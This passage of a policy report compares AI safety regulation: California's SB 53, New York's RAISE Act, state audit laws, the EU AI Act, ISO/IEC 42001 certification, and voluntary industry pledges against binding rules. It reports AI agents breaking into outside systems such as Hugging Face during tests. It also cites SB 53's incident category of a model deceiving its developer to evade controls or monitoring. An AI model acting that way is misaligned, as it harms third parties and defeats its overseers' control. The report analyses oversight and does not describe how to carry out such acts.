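SB 53, the California law that also protects some whistleblowers, requires less structure than the accord but carries penalties. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

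These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. It must also describe the company's internal governance and how the company manages risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

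SB 53 doesn't require a board committee or an outside audit. A developer must describe how it uses third parties but may use them very little. The voluntary accord goes further than the law on both points.

SB 53 can turn a company's own promises into legal duties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its published framework, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to file a required report. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that promises little takes on few such duties. For example, xAI's framework doesn't specify who may change the company's system prompts, so an unreviewed change like the one in May 2025 might not clearly violate it.

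#### What developers have to report

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Without such reports, a regulator may never hear of a model that only the developer's staff can use. The requirement is only a partial solution because the office receives the company's conclusions but does not get to test the model.

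Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

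The Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow this list is. Nobody died or was hurt, so it would be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether that had happened. A state that wants early warnings should also require reports of serious unauthorised access, even when nobody is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. A short deadline produces less accurate reports, but regulators can accept a provisional report and ask for a fuller one later.

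*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore trusts developers to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, which the government can verify and use to write better rules. The report calls the law a critical first step, but concludes that the state will rely more on trust than on verification unless it has stronger outside evaluators and the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

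### State laws on outside audits

Three states passed laws on outside audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois and California measures, so it has an interest in presenting them as important.

Illinois has gone furthest. Its governor has signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year. It also sets rules for the auditors' access, how long companies keep the results and what they publish. Like SB 53, it requires a published safety framework and reports before new models go into use.

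California has begun by regulating who may audit AI developers, but it does not yet require developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards for auditing firms, which the state calls independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or carrying out AI audits. In Virginia, which is at an earlier stage, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

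Illinois's audit mandate and California's auditor registry are each inadequate without the other. A company that must buy an audit but can choose any auditor will be tempted to pick an undemanding one, and registered auditors can do little about a developer that never asks them for an audit.

The coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after it approved Enron's books as evidence that auditors have a strong reason to be honest. The case also shows the limits of requiring audits, because American law already required Enron to have one, and Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. In 2002, Congress created a regulator for the auditors of listed companies and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Lawmakers could write similar rules for AI auditors before a similar scandal happens.

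### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers of any government discussed here. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, protect them against theft and tampering, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or in another way.

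For the first year, the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Unlike METR, which works inside Anthropic by invitation, the Commission does not need a company's invitation. Fines go up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine a company for refusing it information or access.

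The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or price life insurance, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A European employer that screens applicants with AI therefore has another year or more before it must meet the Act's requirements for human oversight. Other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, already apply.

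#### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The break-ins of 2026 may lead to the first test of the Commission's powers. In October, The Next Web relayed a Euronews report that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law, and a company can challenge any fine in the EU's courts.

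The Commission may have trouble showing that the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests. The argument is stronger for an unreleased model, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into an outside system in January, than for one that customers were already using. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test is no longer exempt once an agent reaches a stranger's servers. However, legislators wrote that phrase with planned trials in mind.

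Timing could be another obstacle, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the developers' duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine them for breaches. If the companies win on either point, it will show that the EU's law is weakest during development, when these agents got out.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Many companies will encounter ISO/IEC 42001 when they buy or sell AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to manage its AI.

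To get a certificate, a company decides which parts of its business the system covers and assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people. It then chooses its controls, compares them with the 38 listed in the standard, and explains why it left any out. It must also run internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An outside certification body reads the company's documents, then uses interviews and samples of records to check whether staff follow them. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check each year.

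A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has an organised way of managing AI and that an outsider has seen it working. A vendor without an inventory, named owners or a process for handling incidents would struggle to get certified. But the certification body doesn't test whether a particular model is safe, and the company decides how much risk to accept.

Schellman, Desai's company, certified Anthropic's AI management system in January 2025. Within the certificate's normal three-year term, Anthropic's bioweapon filters failed to run on contractors' chats for almost a year, and its models broke into outside organisations during tests. These failures don't mean Anthropic obtained the certificate improperly. A company can have a sound process for managing risk and still leave an internet connection open, so customers who took the certificate as a guarantee against such failures expected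 too much.

If the vendor of the claims agent offers such a certificate, the insurer should ask for its scope and for the list of controls the vendor left out. The certificate might cover the vendor's head office and its chat product but not the claims agent. It also doesn't show whether the agent understands hail cover, and holding it doesn't automatically count as complying with the EU's AI Act.

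Some newer schemes add technical tests. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and a company called AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a service provider's controls, with direct tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly tests would suit an agent that its vendor updates every month much better than annual ones. A company that wants guidance without a certificate can use the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2023. The framework is free and voluntary, but the Transparency Coalition reports that state lawmakers are using it as a baseline for binding standards.

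### The instruments compared

The state audit laws are still taking shape, so the table leaves them out.

| Instrument | Main duty | Who is bound | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Controls, a checking team, an outside assessor and a board committee | Six companies, by their own promise | Auditors the company chooses, and its own board | No penalty, though a false claim of compliance could lead to a lawsuit |
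| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report internal-use risks and serious incidents | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; if it is among the most capable, also test it, reduce risks and report incidents | Companies that supply such models in the EU | European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; loss of market access |
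| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks, keep logs and provide human oversight, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Companies that supply or use such systems | Often the supplier first, then national authorities | For most breaches, the same maximum fine |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a management system for AI | Companies that choose to, or whose customers insist | A certification body the company pays | Loss of the certificate, and perhaps of customers |

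The sums in the last column differ enormously. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, while a $1 million penalty in California is less than half an hour's revenue. The state could seek several penalties at once, and executives dislike being sued for any amount, but a developer that expected to earn tens of millions from an early launch could treat a single fine as a minor expense.

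### The case for self-policing

Companies can act faster than legislatures. The accord's first deadlines fall 93 days after the companies signed it. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its first high-risk duties will apply only after more than three years, enough time for about eleven generations of models at the recent pace of releases. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave evaluators access to their companies within weeks of promising it, though no law required them to.

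Companies also know more than governments do. Ziosi and coauthors acknowledge that frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise. A legislator would have had trouble thinking of OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, and OpenAI can shorten it to 20 minutes next month if 30 proves too long. Governments can hire experts, but companies can too, and they usually pay better. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

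A pledge may also be the only measure that every rival will accept. The companies that signed the accord disagree about how dangerous AI is. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and something the whole industry could agree to, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

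The administration's political case rests on working with AI companies and staying ahead of China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for cooperating with the companies over regulating them. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reports that Trump would not pursue joint safety work with Beijing. The argument is that American rules would mainly help China's developers catch up if those developers face no equivalent limits.

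This is a good reason to avoid rules that cause long delays, but a weak reason to avoid outside audits. Even a moderately thorough audit costs a frontier developer very little compared with what it spends on computing. Delay is the larger burden, but a law can limit it by letting auditors work during development and allowing a release to be stopped only for serious findings. Better protection against theft and tampering would also make it harder for a rival country to steal American models.

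### The case for binding rules

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Self-policing is a problem because it leaves developers to judge their own conduct, as Anthropic did when it changed its own thresholds. Under the accord, developers would also choose the auditor.

Voluntary effort is also uneven. The best evidence comes from an earlier set of White House commitments, which AI companies began signing in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. On the promise to secure model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the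 study measured disclosure, and a company may have good reasons not to publicise its security, companies probably kept their promises better than these scores suggest. But the public can't rely on the promise to secure model weights if it can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing is keeping it.

Later behaviour has been just as mixed. When the EU published its Code of Practice in 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act. The clearest advantage of a law is that it covers companies that would rather not take part, which may be the ones that most need checking.

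Pledges also become less reliable when they start to matter. A company can easily keep a promise to hire an auditor when the auditor finds nothing serious. Keeping it is harder when a finding would delay a major launch by two months and a competitor is about to release its own model. Each of the six companies would then have to trust the other five to keep their word in the same position, with no way to check. An enforceable rule would help the careful companies because they could delay a launch without having to assume that their rivals would cheat.

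Binding rules also have a mixed record. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to apply, SB 53 may not cover the most serious known incidents, and a badly written law can produce documents that nobody uses. Desai also warns that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers. These problems are reasons to write better rules and to scale requirements to the danger, as SB 53 tries to do with its revenue threshold. Companies that police themselves still have a conflict of interest, however good their intentions.

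Laws should settle which companies need an outside audit, who is independent enough to do it, which incidents a company must report and what the penalty is for refusing. Developers and evaluators should work out the tests, because any test written into a statute would soon be out of date. The accord's four layers would make a reasonable first draft of such a law if legislators added a definition of independence, a deadline for the audit and a fine large enough to matter to the company.

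Buyers would benefit too, since they can't inspect a developer themselves. Neither the accord nor SB 53 puts any duty on an insurer that only uses a claims agent, but the insurer's own regulator will still hold it responsible for the agent. Until the law provides more protection, the insurer can get a little of it by contract. The vendor could agree to pass on the scope and exclusions of every outside assessment, and to tell the insurer within a day of learning about a serious incident involving the model behind the agent.
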